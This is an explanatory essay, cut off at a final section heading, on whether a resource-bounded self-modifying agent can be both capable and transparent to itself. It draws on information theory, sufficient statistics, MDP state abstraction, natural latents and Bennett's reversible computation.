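# Can a resource-bounded, self-modifying agent be both highly capable and transparent to itself?

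## What is the claimed trade-off?

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. Every real agent is resource-bounded, meaning that it has finite memory, computing time and bandwidth. Some agents are also self-modifying, meaning that they can change their own code, parameters, memory or learning rule. The version of the agent that exists after such a change is its successor. The claimed trade-off is that what makes a resource-bounded, self-modifying agent good at its task also makes it harder for the agent to find out what it is, why it is that way and what its successor will do.

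Capability is how well an agent achieves its goals across the environments it may meet, within its resource limits. Self-transparency is its ability to inspect its own code, state, history and reasons, and to get true answers. Self-knowledge is stable if it stays true and readable after the agent changes itself. An agent "knows" something here if it can compute a true answer about it, whether or not the agent is conscious.

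A program that plans routes for a delivery van has room in memory for only a week of trip records, so every Sunday it summarizes the week in a few rules and deletes the records. One rule is to avoid the river bridge between seven and nine in the morning. That rule is an abstraction, a summary that maps many different experiences to one representation. Roadworks, school traffic and a broken signal would each have led to the same rule. The rule makes the program better at its job, because looking it up is much faster than searching years of trips at every junction. In spring the program rewrites its planner for speed and turns the rule into a twelve-minute penalty on one stretch of road. A year later another rewrite merges that penalty with forty others into a table of travel times. The van now runs on time, but if the depot manager asks why it never takes the bridge, the program can produce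 only a number from the table, and it cannot check whether the reason for that number still holds.

Classical theories of rational choice mostly leave out such troubles. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, contrasts a video game player, who can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself, with an agent inside the world it acts on. The inside agent is smaller than its world and made of the same sort of parts, so it can reason about its own parts and improve them. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives a compact formal model of such improvement. At each step *t*, the agent chooses a pair, *a*ₜ = (*ǎ*ₜ, *p*ₜ₊₁), where *ǎ*ₜ acts on the world and *p*ₜ₊₁ names the policy (the rule that turns past observations into actions) that the agent will follow at the next step. An agent can also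 change more than its policy. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into five parts: the hypotheses it can represent, the algorithm that updates them, the layer that decides which edits to accept, the memory, and the interface that supplies reward.

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

An agent may know four different things about itself.

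| Object of knowledge | Question | In the van program |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | What program is running? | The text of the planner |
| Present state | What does memory hold now? | The table of costs, the van's position |
| History | What happened, and what changed? | The trip records, the dates of the rewrites |
| Reasons and consequences | Why this design, and what would follow from changing it? | Why the bridge is costly, what a lower penalty would do |

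An agent can have access to its code without access to its state. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own source text but not the contents of the machine's registers or main memory. More commonly, a program can read its battery level and memory use but not its source.

Code and state together are not always enough to reconstruct history. If roadworks and school traffic lead to the same table of costs, the program can't tell from the table which one caused it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026), which proposes software agents built around a complete log of events, notes that a self-modifying agent on a conventional architecture leaves no faithful record of the change and no way to undo it. Code, state and history are still related, because a deterministic program that has its starting code and a full log of its inputs can replay the log to recompute its present state, if it has enough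 time.

Reasons and consequences are the hardest to obtain. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, construct a program that can simulate its own source code for a limited number of steps, and prove that no general procedure decides whether a rewrite of such a program is an improvement. An agent with complete access to its code may therefore still be unable to determine some consequences of changing it. A log contains reasons only if someone wrote them into it. A maintenance note such as "penalty added for roadworks, remove in June" gives the reason for a change without including any code. Maes (1987), in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, lists documentation, history and explanation among the uses of the information that a software object may carry about itself. This information can include who created the object and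 what constraints it must satisfy.

Self-transparency requires an agent's account of itself to be true, not just fluent. Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model may report uncertainty about an answer because people write that way in similar contexts, not because it has monitored anything.

### The argument in five premises

No accepted theorem establishes the trade-off, and there appears to be no direct formal statement of the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction from several literatures, each of which supports one or two steps.

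1. An agent's resources are finite.
2. In a rich environment, high capability requires abstraction.
3. An abstraction maps many originals to one summary, so the agent cannot recover the original from the summary.
4. Self-knowledge requires access to the original.
5. Each rewrite builds on earlier abstractions, so the losses accumulate.

The conclusion is that high capability and stable self-transparency conflict.

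Hardly anyone disputes that resources are finite. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) shows by construction that if the environment's own dynamics simulate the agent, the environment necessarily has more capacity than the agent. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, suggests that limits on memory and computing may matter only temporarily if both keep growing exponentially. But growing resources are still finite, and a larger agent has more of itself to know. The open question about premise 1 is how a limited agent should divide its resources between acting and knowing itself.

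Premise 2 has a formal counterpart in economics. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision maker with limited memory who must learn which of *N* possible states the world is in. If memory grows faster than the complexity of the problem, the world is "small", and the best achievable loss shrinks to zero as *N* grows. Otherwise the world is "big", and the paper shows that the decision maker effectively ignores almost all of the states under any rule for updating memory. So the premise holds for big worlds. It doesn't hold for a program that plays only chess endgames and has a complete table of them, because the program can look up the right move in every position it will meet. The theorem concerns facts about the world, not what an agent forgets about itself.

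The many-to-one step follows mostly from counting. Ten-bit records can take 1,024 values and four-bit summaries only 16, so on average 64 records share a summary, and the summary alone cannot identify which of them it came from. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) describes information as distinctions that a system preserves as it evolves, and says that collapsing those distinctions is an irreversible loss that requires a minimum amount of physical resources. Fagan's framework is speculative (it extends to gravity and black holes), but the counting argument does not depend on it.

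The counting does not show whether the loss matters, which depends on what disappears when an agent compresses experience into an abstraction. It also does not show that the agent has to discard the original record. A van program that kept its trip records alongside its rules would have lost nothing. The move from premise 3 to the conclusion therefore depends on whether an agent can keep the original record, and on what resources that would take.

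Premise 4 is the most doubtful of the five. In its favour, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of theorems about the limits of AI, contains the argument that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the full trace of the computation that produced it. Many simpler explanations fit the same output, and the output alone is not enough to identify the true one. Yet the same survey defines awareness of a process as having a predictive model of it that is simpler than the process. On that definition, an agent that accepted only the full trace of its own computation would never be self-aware.

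The argument also uses "original" in two senses. In premise 3 it means the agent's experience of the world, and in premise 4 it means the agent's code, state, history and reasons. The van program can forget every trip and still hold an exact copy of its code, since it runs on that code. The argument therefore applies most strongly to history and reasons, and needs separate support for code and state. The test for code and state is whether an agent can contain a complete model of itself. *Embedded Agency* notes that an exact model would have to be as big as the whole agent. The test for consequences is whether an agent can verify a more capable version of itself before becoming it.

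Only part of premise 5 is secure. If one rewrite merges two histories into a single representation, no later rewrite that works from that representation can separate them again, so the agent cannot reverse the loss without outside information. But the loss need not keep growing, because a later rewrite may merge nothing new or may draw on records outside the agent. Whether small errors build up over many rewrites is partly a mathematical question, and evidence from actual self-modifying software also bears on it. One test of the conclusion itself is whether more capable neural networks have less information about their own workings. One version of the claim appeals to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

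### The strong and the weak reading

"Conflict" can mean two things. On the strong reading, high capability and stable self-transparency cannot coexist. On the weak reading, the best achievable combinations of the two form a frontier, along which increasing one means reducing the other.

For a fixed resource budget *B*, let *T*(*c*) be the greatest stable self-transparency that any agent with capability of at least *c* can reach. *T* can never rise with *c*, because requiring more capability can only rule agents out. The weak reading adds that *T* falls over some range of *c*. The strong reading adds that beyond some level of capability, *T* drops below whatever minimum counts as self-transparency.

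These claims call for different evidence. A single highly capable agent with stable self-transparency would refute the strong reading at that level of capability. It would not refute the weak reading, since the agent might have been even more capable with less self-knowledge. Finding one agent that beats another on both counts would not refute the weak reading either, because the worse agent may be poorly designed, or the better one may have a larger machine, which allows more of both. Finite resources point towards the weak reading, because memory used for trip records can't also be used for the map. The strong reading requires showing, in addition, that any record small enough to leave the agent highly capable is inadequate for self-transparency.

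Some theorems rule out complete self-transparency but do not prove the strong reading, because they apply to mediocre agents as well as excellent ones. A trade-off requires self-transparency to decrease as capability rises. *Impossibility Results in AI* includes a theorem that if computing resources are limited and every process uses some of them, then every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) argues from logic that a policy of disclosing all truths about a consistent and sufficiently expressive system cannot cover all of them. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves a theorem that severely restricts self-observation and self-representation in physical systems generally.

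### Earlier versions of the claim

Maes came close to the core of the difficulty in 1987. She studied reflective systems, which are programs that contain a representation of themselves, linked so that changing either the program or the representation changes the other. In most of the languages she surveyed, the representation was also the program that ran the system. It had to be both a good basis for reasoning about the system and efficient to run, and Maes called these "often contradicting requirements". The alternative was to keep one representation to run and another to reason about. The interpreter would then have to keep the two consistent, and she considered it an open question how far anyone could build this. Her argument doesn't depend on lost information or repeated rewriting, so it supports only a trade-off at a given moment.

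In 2012, participants in an online forum discussed agents that rewrite their own code so that other agents can inspect it and trust them. One objected that not every algorithm can be put into a more legible form, and that an agent that turned itself into a regular expression (a simple pattern-matching formula) could then do only what regular expressions can do. Another replied that the agent need not convert all of itself, and could adopt a transparent strategy for one situation and then return to its ordinary code. The exchange concerned legibility to others, but the reply also applies to self-inspection, since the loss of capability may be limited to one part of the agent for part of the time.

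*Limits to Legibility* applies the idea to people. It argues that some should specialise in very transparent reasoning, while others are better off getting good at Go, since legibility has hidden drawbacks. As a compromise, it suggests that a player can leave their intuition opaque but state what trained it, such as play at national level. That statement amounts to a small provenance record, a stored account of the data behind an abstraction.

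The claim that losses accumulate has been argued less carefully. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* uses "lossy" for the friction that slows AI models' contribution to building better models. A comment at Interconnects, written in the voice of an AI agent, goes further and claims that compressing experience into capability is always lossy and that the losses compound. The comment offers no data, and its authorship is unverified.

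*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) more formally examines a related conflict between edits that raise an agent's utility and the agent's ability to keep learning. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, learning guarantees that hold for any data distribution are preserved only if there is a uniform cap on the capacity of the models the agent can reach by editing itself. This conflict does not involve the agent's knowledge of itself.

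Other authors see self-access as a source of capability. Schaul describes a spectrum of self-modifying systems from a 2010 article he wrote with Jürgen Schmidhuber. The systems differ in how much of themselves they can modify and how much access they have to their own workings. The fully self-referential agent, at the far end, can observe and modify any aspect of itself except things such as its hardware and the laws of physics. Schaul argues that this agent has, in principle, the highest performance ceiling, because fixed structure limits performance in the long run. Gaining control over a fixed part cannot lower the ceiling, since the agent can always set that part back to its old value.

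The argument is sound, but it concerns only the maximum capability an agent could reach, and Schaul sets resource limits aside for most of his paper. He also allows that the dynamics of learning could keep an agent from reaching that maximum. More importantly, the proof uses only the agent's power to modify itself, so an agent that could change a component without understanding it would have the same maximum.

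*Exo* (2026), a runtime for agents that edit their own harness (the code, prompts, tools and memory around a language model), is based on the more practical view that self-improving systems need visibility into their own behaviour to be effective. Zhang and colleagues go furthest and conjecture an "introspection threshold". In their formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it contains a description of itself and an interpreter that can read it. They also find that each new function has to appear twice, once in the running program and once in the description. If they are right, there may be no trade-off at the lower end of the frontier, where an agent needs more self-knowledge to improve at all. A conflict could begin only further up, where the description competes with the task for the same memory.

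## What is lost when experience is compressed into an abstraction?

Information theory measures how much information an agent loses when it replaces its experience with a summary. Whether the loss matters depends on the set of explanations the agent considers possible for its experience, and a self-modifying agent can change that set.

### What later processing cannot restore

The entropy of an uncertain quantity *X* is a lower limit on the average number of bits it takes to record the value of *X*:

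*H*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(1/*P*(*x*))

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, while a flip that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits because the result is easier to predict. If *T* is a summary of *X*, *H*(*X*|*T*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains for an agent with only *T*. The mutual information, *I*(*X*;*T*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*T*), is how much the agent learns about *X* from *T*.

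Suppose the agent deletes *X*, keeps *T*, and later computes *Z* from *T* alone. Then *I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*T*), by the data processing inequality. Because *Z* comes only from *T*, the two together reveal no more about *X* than *T* does, and *Z* by itself cannot reveal more than the two together. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that nearly the same law holds for Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a single string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The loss therefore does not depend on averaging over probabilities.

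The inequality does not account for how much computing an agent can do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an observer with limited computing power can gain usable information just by computing. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that started from the short rules of a game, used no human data, and became a large model with superhuman skill. Classical measures of information show almost no gain from this process. The paper therefore defines epiplexity, a measure of the structure that such an observer can extract from data, and argues that computation can increase it.

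AlphaZero could work out good moves because they follow from the rules of the game. A lost history cannot be recovered this way. For example, the cause of an old traffic jam cannot be worked out from a table of travel times.

The inequality also leaves out limits on computing power, which can make information inaccessible even when it is present. As Finzi and colleagues note, the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks like noise to any observer that lacks the seed and can run only polynomial-time algorithms (roughly, those whose running time grows manageably with the size of the input). Likewise, an agent's state could determine its whole history even if the agent had no practical way to compute that history. Such an agent would have lost no information in Shannon's sense, but it still couldn't get true answers about its past.

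### A thousand coin flips

Some losses are harmless. In 1920, the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea of a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the unknowns of a given model. Formally, *T* is sufficient for an unknown parameter *θ* if the probability of the full data *X*, given *T*, does not depend on *θ*. In terms of mutual information, this means *I*(*θ*;*T*) = *I*(*θ*;*X*) whatever the agent believed about *θ* beforehand. *T* may therefore omit much of the detail in *X* without losing any information about *θ*.

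An agent sees 1,000 coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with a fixed but unknown chance *p* of heads. A particular sequence with *k* heads then has probability

*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

The order of the flips does not appear in this formula. For any given *k*, all orders are equally likely whatever *p* is, so the number of heads is sufficient. If the agent began by treating every value of *p* as equally likely, it assigns probability (*k* + 1)/1,002 to heads on the next flip, whether it kept the full record or only *k*.

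The number of heads in 1,000 coin flips can take 1,001 values, so it fits in about 10 bits. If the count is 500, about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ sequences could have produced it, and identifying the true one would take about 995 more bits. The agent loses those bits when it deletes the record of the flips. The loss depends on the count. It is about 78 bits for 10 heads and zero for no heads, because only one sequence has no heads.

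As long as the agent keeps its assumption, its predictions lose nothing. Then it begins to suspect that each flip depends on the one before. The records below all contain 500 heads.

| Record | Switches between heads and tails |
|---|---|
| 500 heads, then 500 tails | 1 |
| Independent flips | About 500 |
| Strict alternation | 999 |

Anyone with the full record could easily tell these cases apart, but the agent has only the number 500 in each case and predicts even odds for the next flip. It also can't use the count to test whether the coin has a fixed bias, since every count from 0 to 1,000 is consistent with some fixed bias. If the coin repeats its last result nine times in ten, an agent that knew this and remembered the last result could guess the next flip correctly 90% of the time, while the agent with only the count would do no better than chance.

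A slightly longer summary would have been enough. If each flip can depend only on the previous one, the first flip, the number of heads and the number of switches are jointly sufficient, and they take about 21 bits. The extra 11 bits would have taken almost no memory, but the agent would have had to know in advance which 11 bits to keep. They would not help if it later suspected that the coin had worn down over the year, because wear would show up as a difference between early and late flips, which the summary does not record.

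A summary is therefore sufficient only relative to a class of models. Widening the class can never make a shorter summary sufficient, and it often requires a longer one. If the agent allows every probability distribution over sequences of 1,000 flips, only the complete record or an equivalent is sufficient. Statisticians meet this problem whenever they check a model. Casella and Berger's textbook, quoted in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013), states that most model checking necessarily uses statistics other than a sufficient one. For example, statisticians often check the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted model, which a sufficient statistic doesn't preserve.

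This matters especially for an agent that can modify itself, because it can change which hypotheses it can represent. While its class of models stays fixed, it can forget the order of the flips without predicting any worse, but if it adopts a wider class, its memory may lack information the new models need. New flips can repair its predictions, provided that the coin is still there and still behaves as it did, but they cannot show whether the old flips were independent. The agent has therefore lost part of the reason for its own design, and it cannot check whether its predecessor had good grounds for keeping only the count.

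### How often is a short summary enough?

An agent could avoid this trouble if there were a short statistic that was sufficient for every model it might ever adopt. A theorem from the 1930s makes this unlikely. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, was one of its discoverers, and it now bears the names of Pitman, Koopman and Darmois. It concerns data points drawn independently from one distribution with an unknown parameter *θ*. Subject to some conditions, a sufficient statistic whose length stays fixed as the data accumulate exists only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family, which means that its density has the form

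*p*(*x*|*θ*) = *h*(*x*) exp(*η*(*θ*)·*t*(*x*) − *A*(*θ*))

Here *t*(*x*) is a short list of numbers computed from one data point, *η*(*θ*) is a list of weights that depend on the parameter, *h*(*x*) does not involve the parameter, and *A*(*θ*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of many independent data points is the product of their individual probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The parameter therefore interacts with the data only through the total Σ*t*(*xᵢ*), so that total is sufficient. Lecture notes from MIT set out this easier direction of the theorem. For the coin, *t*(*x*) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the total is the number of heads. For a bell curve with unknown mean and variance, the sum of the values and the sum of their squares are sufficient, even for a million measurements.

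The harder direction, that nothing else will do, needs the conditions:

- The range of possible values must not depend on *θ*. If waiting times are spread evenly between zero and an unknown maximum, the longest wait so far is sufficient, although this is not an exponential family.
- The density must be smooth. *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) records that Pitman and Koopman assumed a density that was at least differentiable in both *x* and *θ*.
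- The statistic must be well behaved too. Otherwise one could interleave the digits of a thousand real numbers to make a single real number and call it a one-number summary, which no finite memory could hold.

"Fixed length" refers to how many numbers the agent keeps, not how many bits they take up. The count of heads needs about 10 bits after a thousand flips and 20 after a million.

Many ordinary models fall outside the exponential families. Suppose the van's travel times cluster around one unknown value on normal days and another on bad days. This mixture of two bell curves is not an exponential family, so no fixed set of running totals keeps all the information the trips provide about the two values. An agent with fixed memory and a long life must then lose some information, even within its current model. The theorem does not show that the loss is large, because it covers only exact sufficiency.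 Rate-distortion theory covers the minimum error achievable with a given number of bits.

### Enough for acting, too little for relearning

An agent may need much less information to act well than to predict well. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) studies this in Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, rewards, and a discount on later rewards. A state abstraction treats several states as one. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), a paper on reusing abstractions in new tasks, restates the main results. The table lists the abstractions from finest to coarsest. Planning here means computing a policy from a model of the merged states, and Q-learning means estimating the value of each action from experience.

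| What the abstraction preserves | Is the policy from planning optimal? | Is the policy from Q-learning optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for each action | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the value estimates may never settle |
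| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The coarsest abstraction keeps exactly what an agent needs in order to act, but surprisingly, it can fail when the agent uses it to plan. From junction S, the van can reach junction A in 5 minutes or junction B in 2. At both A and B the best action is to drive straight on, but the rest of the trip takes 10 minutes from A and 60 from B, so the best route goes through A and takes 15 minutes. Since A and B share a best action, the coarsest abstraction may merge them. If the van already has the right policy, it still takes the best route, turning towards A at S and driving straight on at the merged junction. But if it discards that policy and plans again, both roads from S appear to lead to the same place, so it picks the shorter one and the trip takes 62 minutes.

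The old policy was correct, but the abstraction did not contain the reasons for it. An abstraction that preserves more information lets the agent answer more questions. One that keeps the best action and its value would never merge A and B, since their values differ. It could still lose how bad the rejected actions were, because the agent needs the value of every action to know that.

Walsh and colleagues demonstrate the same failure in a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Changing the colour is useless and carries a penalty that grows with the colour's current value. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action therefore drops only the counter. One that preserves only the best action and its value also drops the colour, and one that preserves only the best action keeps a single coordinate. In a new task from the same family, standard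 planning with that single coordinate gives a suboptimal policy, while the finer abstractions still give an optimal one. These guarantees assume that the agent has drawn its abstraction from many earlier tasks. The researchers note that methods that search directly among policies may still work with the coarsest abstraction.

Even the finest abstraction in the table depends on a goal. It can merge two streets that differ only in the colour of their houses, because house colour affects neither travel nor reward. If the van's owner starts paying for photographs of red houses, the program must tell those streets apart again, but its memory of past trips doesn't distinguish them. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* describes something similar in language models, which are trained first to predict the next word and later to give responses that people prefer. On Conklin's account, this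 change of objective alters what counts as an error, and the model loses information that was useful only for continuing raw text.

Exact abstraction may also save very little. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study approximate abstractions in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* because a rule that merges only identical situations has nothing to merge if no two are exactly alike. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) warn in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* that discarding information can leave an agent unable to represent good policies, but they also construct abstractions that provably preserve near-optimal ones. Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh (2008) explain in *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models* that accurately predicting even a few features generally requires finer distinctions than those features themselves provide. For example, a van program that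 only needs to predict delays may still have to keep track of school holidays.

### Can compression avoid the loss?

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, makes data smaller and allows it to be restored exactly. But it can remove only redundancy, and the average compressed length cannot fall below the entropy. Random data has almost no redundancy to remove. By the counting argument that Finzi and colleagues review, fewer than one in a thousand random bit strings has a description even ten bits shorter than itself.

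One lossless code for the coin record gives the number of heads, then the position of the actual sequence in a list of all sequences with that number of heads. The raw record takes 1,000 bits, while this code takes about 88 bits if there are 10 heads and about 1,005 if there are 500.

In this lossless code, the count is the abstraction, and the position in the list records everything the abstraction leaves out. Conklin draws too sharp a contrast in arguing that a lossless format memorizes like a lookup table, while a lossy one has to group similar things together and so can generalize. A good lossless code also contains a general pattern, along with the exceptions to it. But an agent acting on the pattern doesn't need the exceptions at that moment, and they can take up most of the space. So the objection is correct that compression does not always lose the original, but an agent that drops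 the exceptions to save space does lose it. Whether the agent could store them elsewhere depends on the resources that would take.

A good abstraction may keep what matters under many goals and many models. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes this idea precise. A latent is a quantity in a model that the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation, meaning that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given the latent. The paper proves that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that *X*₁ alone determines it and so does *X*₂ alone. A latent with both properties is called a natural latent.

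Temperature is the standard example. Two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so either one is enough to determine it, and once it is fixed, their molecular details are roughly independent. The proof uses the fact that anything *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine is information they share. Bob's latent must contain all the information they share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure that his latent determines hers only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each do.

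The result tolerates small errors. In one example, an agent flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and takes the median of each batch. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median on average, and the theorem implies that knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

If Alice is an agent and Bob is its successor, the theorem offers some hope for stable self-knowledge. A successor that reorganized all its concepts would still have its predecessor's natural latents in some form, as long as the conditions held. Wentworth and Lorell discuss translation between people and AI systems and between old and new scientific theories, where the same reasoning applies. They also suggest, on intuitive grounds, that many kinds of system will come to use natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that account for the link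 between the observables.

Because of these conditions, natural latents leave much of the problem unsolved. They do not always exist. An exact one exists only if the observables share some value that each determines exactly, and are independent once that value is given. The two agents must also make the same predictions, but an agent changes its predictions when it starts to treat a coin's flips as dependent on the previous flip. For such a coin, the strength of this dependence would be part of an approximate natural latent between two long batches of flips, since either batch is enough to estimate it. An agent that looked for what the batches had in common might therefore have kept the right 11 bits, but an agent that had already assumed independence would have had no reason to look. Most importantly, redundancy preserves only information that appears in more than one place. The exact order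 of 1,000 random flips occurs only once, and the reason for a particular rewrite may too. Natural latents are therefore better suited to preserving an agent's knowledge of stable features of the world than its knowledge of its own history.

### Is intelligence compression at all?

The argument that learning is compression starts from the mathematical equivalence of prediction and compression. An agent that assigns probability *q* to the next symbol can encode that symbol in about log₂(1/*q*) bits, so better prediction means shorter codes, and a good code can serve as a predictor. Training a language model to predict text therefore minimizes an expected code length. Conklin goes further and attributes a model's ability to generalize to lossy compression.

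*Compression Presupposes Its Object* disputes the whole thesis. It is a weak source because the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing, and its author acknowledges using AI to frame and polish it. But its main arguments can be checked independently. It points out that coding theorems take a class of models or a reference machine as given, but don't explain how an agent should choose or invent one. It also notes that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, combines a compression-based predictor with a separate planner that chooses actions, so even a perfect compressor would do nothing without a planner.

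These points count against identifying intelligence with compression, but premise 2 claims only that high capability in a rich environment requires abstraction. Two of the essay's other examples bear on that claim. A lookup table that stores a correct response to every situation requires no abstraction, but a table with one entry for every sequence of 1,000 coin flips would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, too many for any resource-bounded agent to store. An agent that acts only on what it currently perceives may do well if everything relevant is in view, but it has no access to its history.

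The essay's argument about search is more useful to an opponent of the trade-off. Someone looking for a lamp filament material can rule out most candidates with a few rules about melting points, but a redundant table of the same facts would work just as well. The searcher needs relevant information, even if it isn't in its shortest form. An agent could therefore keep more than the minimum without choosing worse actions, if it had enough memory and could find the relevant entries in time.

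## Can the agent keep the original record, and at what price?

An agent can act on its summaries and still keep the records behind them, for example on a separate disk that it does not consult while planning. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) makes keeping the records the first rule of his design for curious machines: "If you can store the data, do not throw it away!" His agent stores its whole raw history of actions and observations, because that history is the only basis for what it can know about the world, and then uses computing time to compress it.

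An engineered agent could keep much more than its observations. People find their own brains obscure partly because evolution left no documentation. A designed mind could consist of separate modules with comments, test results and an archive of old versions. Even a part that nobody understands, such as a neural network, could carry a label stating its training task and which of its properties the other modules depend on. Such an agent would look up the note to find out why it avoids the bridge. If a rewrite turned out badly, the agent would restore the earlier version.

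Archiving the original record would invalidate the inference from premise 3 to the conclusion only if the agent could store the record, find the relevant part, understand it, and have reason to believe it was unaltered.

### Storage

Schmidhuber argues that storing everything is realistic. A human life rarely lasts much longer than 3 × 10⁹ seconds. He roughly estimates that half of the brain's synapses could hold about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, enough to record a lifetime at 100,000 bits per second, a rate comparable to that of a film of reasonable resolution. That is 37.5 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks.

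A record of the agent's own computation would be far larger. Schmidhuber also considers an agent that executes 10 trillion elementary operations per second. If it logged one bit per operation, it would fill the same 37.5 terabytes in 30 seconds. So an agent may have room to store everything it observes in its lifetime but only a very short stretch of its own computation.

Deleting records also dissipates energy, though very little. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must generate entropy whenever it discards information about its previous state. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature *T* dissipates at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so erasing the whole 37.5 terabytes would dissipate at least about a millionth of a joule. That is far too little to influence what an agent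 keeps, but the principle led another physicist, Charles Bennett, to ask whether a computer has to discard information at all.

### Recomputing the past

An ordinary computer overwrites data as it runs, so its present state is usually compatible with several previous ones. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, proved that a machine can perform the same computations without this ambiguity. His machine works in three stages:

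1. It carries out the computation and records on a separate history tape which rule it applied at each step.
2. It copies the output onto a blank tape.
3. It runs the first stage backwards, which blanks the history tape and turns the original output back into the input.

At the end, the machine holds the input and the copied output, and the rest of its memory is blank. Without the third stage, saving the history would only postpone the erasure, as Landauer had pointed out, because the machine would have to wipe the tape before reusing it. The third stage works because the history follows from the machine's rules and its input, so the machine can remove it without losing information. The computation takes about twice as many steps as usual and needs temporary space for one record per step.

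The machine needs less space if it saves checkpoints, which are copies of its state. Bennett showed that if a job takes *n* steps and uses *s* squares of memory, dividing it into √(*n*/*s*) segments cuts the temporary storage to about 2√(*ns*) squares. For a million steps and 100 squares of memory, that means 100 segments and 20,000 squares of temporary storage instead of about a million. However, the machine has to perform every original step twice forwards and twice backwards.

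In 1989 he published a nested version that needs even less space. Here one "run" of a segment means the whole cycle of computing, copying and retracing it. To advance by two segments, the machine does the following:

1. It runs the first segment and saves the state at the end.
2. It runs the second segment from there and saves the new state.
3. It runs the first segment in reverse to clear the middle checkpoint.

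These three runs moved the machine forward two segments and left only the first and last states in memory. The machine can treat the two segments as one larger segment and repeat the procedure, which takes 9 runs for 4 segments and 27 for 8. After ten doublings, it has advanced 2¹⁰ = 1,024 segments in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, about 58 times as many as it would need if it only ran forward. It never stores more than eleven states besides the starting one (ten intermediate checkpoints and the newest state).

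Grouping more segments at each level saves time but takes more memory. Advancing by *k* segments takes 2*k* − 1 runs, so the figures for 1,024 segments are:

| Grouping | Segment runs | Most saved states, besides the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of 2 | 59,049 | 11 |
| Five levels of 4 | 16,807 | 16 |
| Two levels of 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| One level of 1,024 | 2,047 | 1,024 |

A computation that takes time *T* and memory *S* has a reversible version whose time grows as *T*¹⁺ᵋ/*S*ᵋ and whose memory grows as *S*(1 + log(*T*/*S*)), for any *ε* above zero. A smaller *ε* reduces the time but multiplies the memory by roughly *ε*2¹ᐟᵋ, which grows without limit as *ε* approaches zero.

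An agent that only wants to inspect its past can do better than this, because it can erase information. Suppose it saves its state at the start and after every 32 segments. It can then recover its state after any of 1,024 segments by rerunning at most 31 of them from one of 32 saved states. If the saved state includes the agent's code, the rerun also recreates old versions of that code, as long as each rewrite was fully determined by the agent's state and inputs.

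But rerunning recovers only the agent's internal computation. Bennett's general-purpose machine has to keep its input, because different inputs can lead to the same output. An agent's input includes everything it has observed, so it cannot recompute observations it has deleted. It also cannot recompute its random choices unless it saved the random numbers or the seed that generated them.

The agent has to store its observations, which are relatively few, but it can recompute its internal steps, which are too numerous to store. A deterministic agent can therefore keep its whole history recoverable, as long as it has enough time and its hardware still behaves the same way. This removes much of the support for premise 3 as a claim about what an agent must lose.

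A replay is less useful for finding reasons. It would show each step the van program took to merge forty penalties into a table, but someone would still have to work out which of the millions of steps mattered and why.

### Programs that kept their reasons

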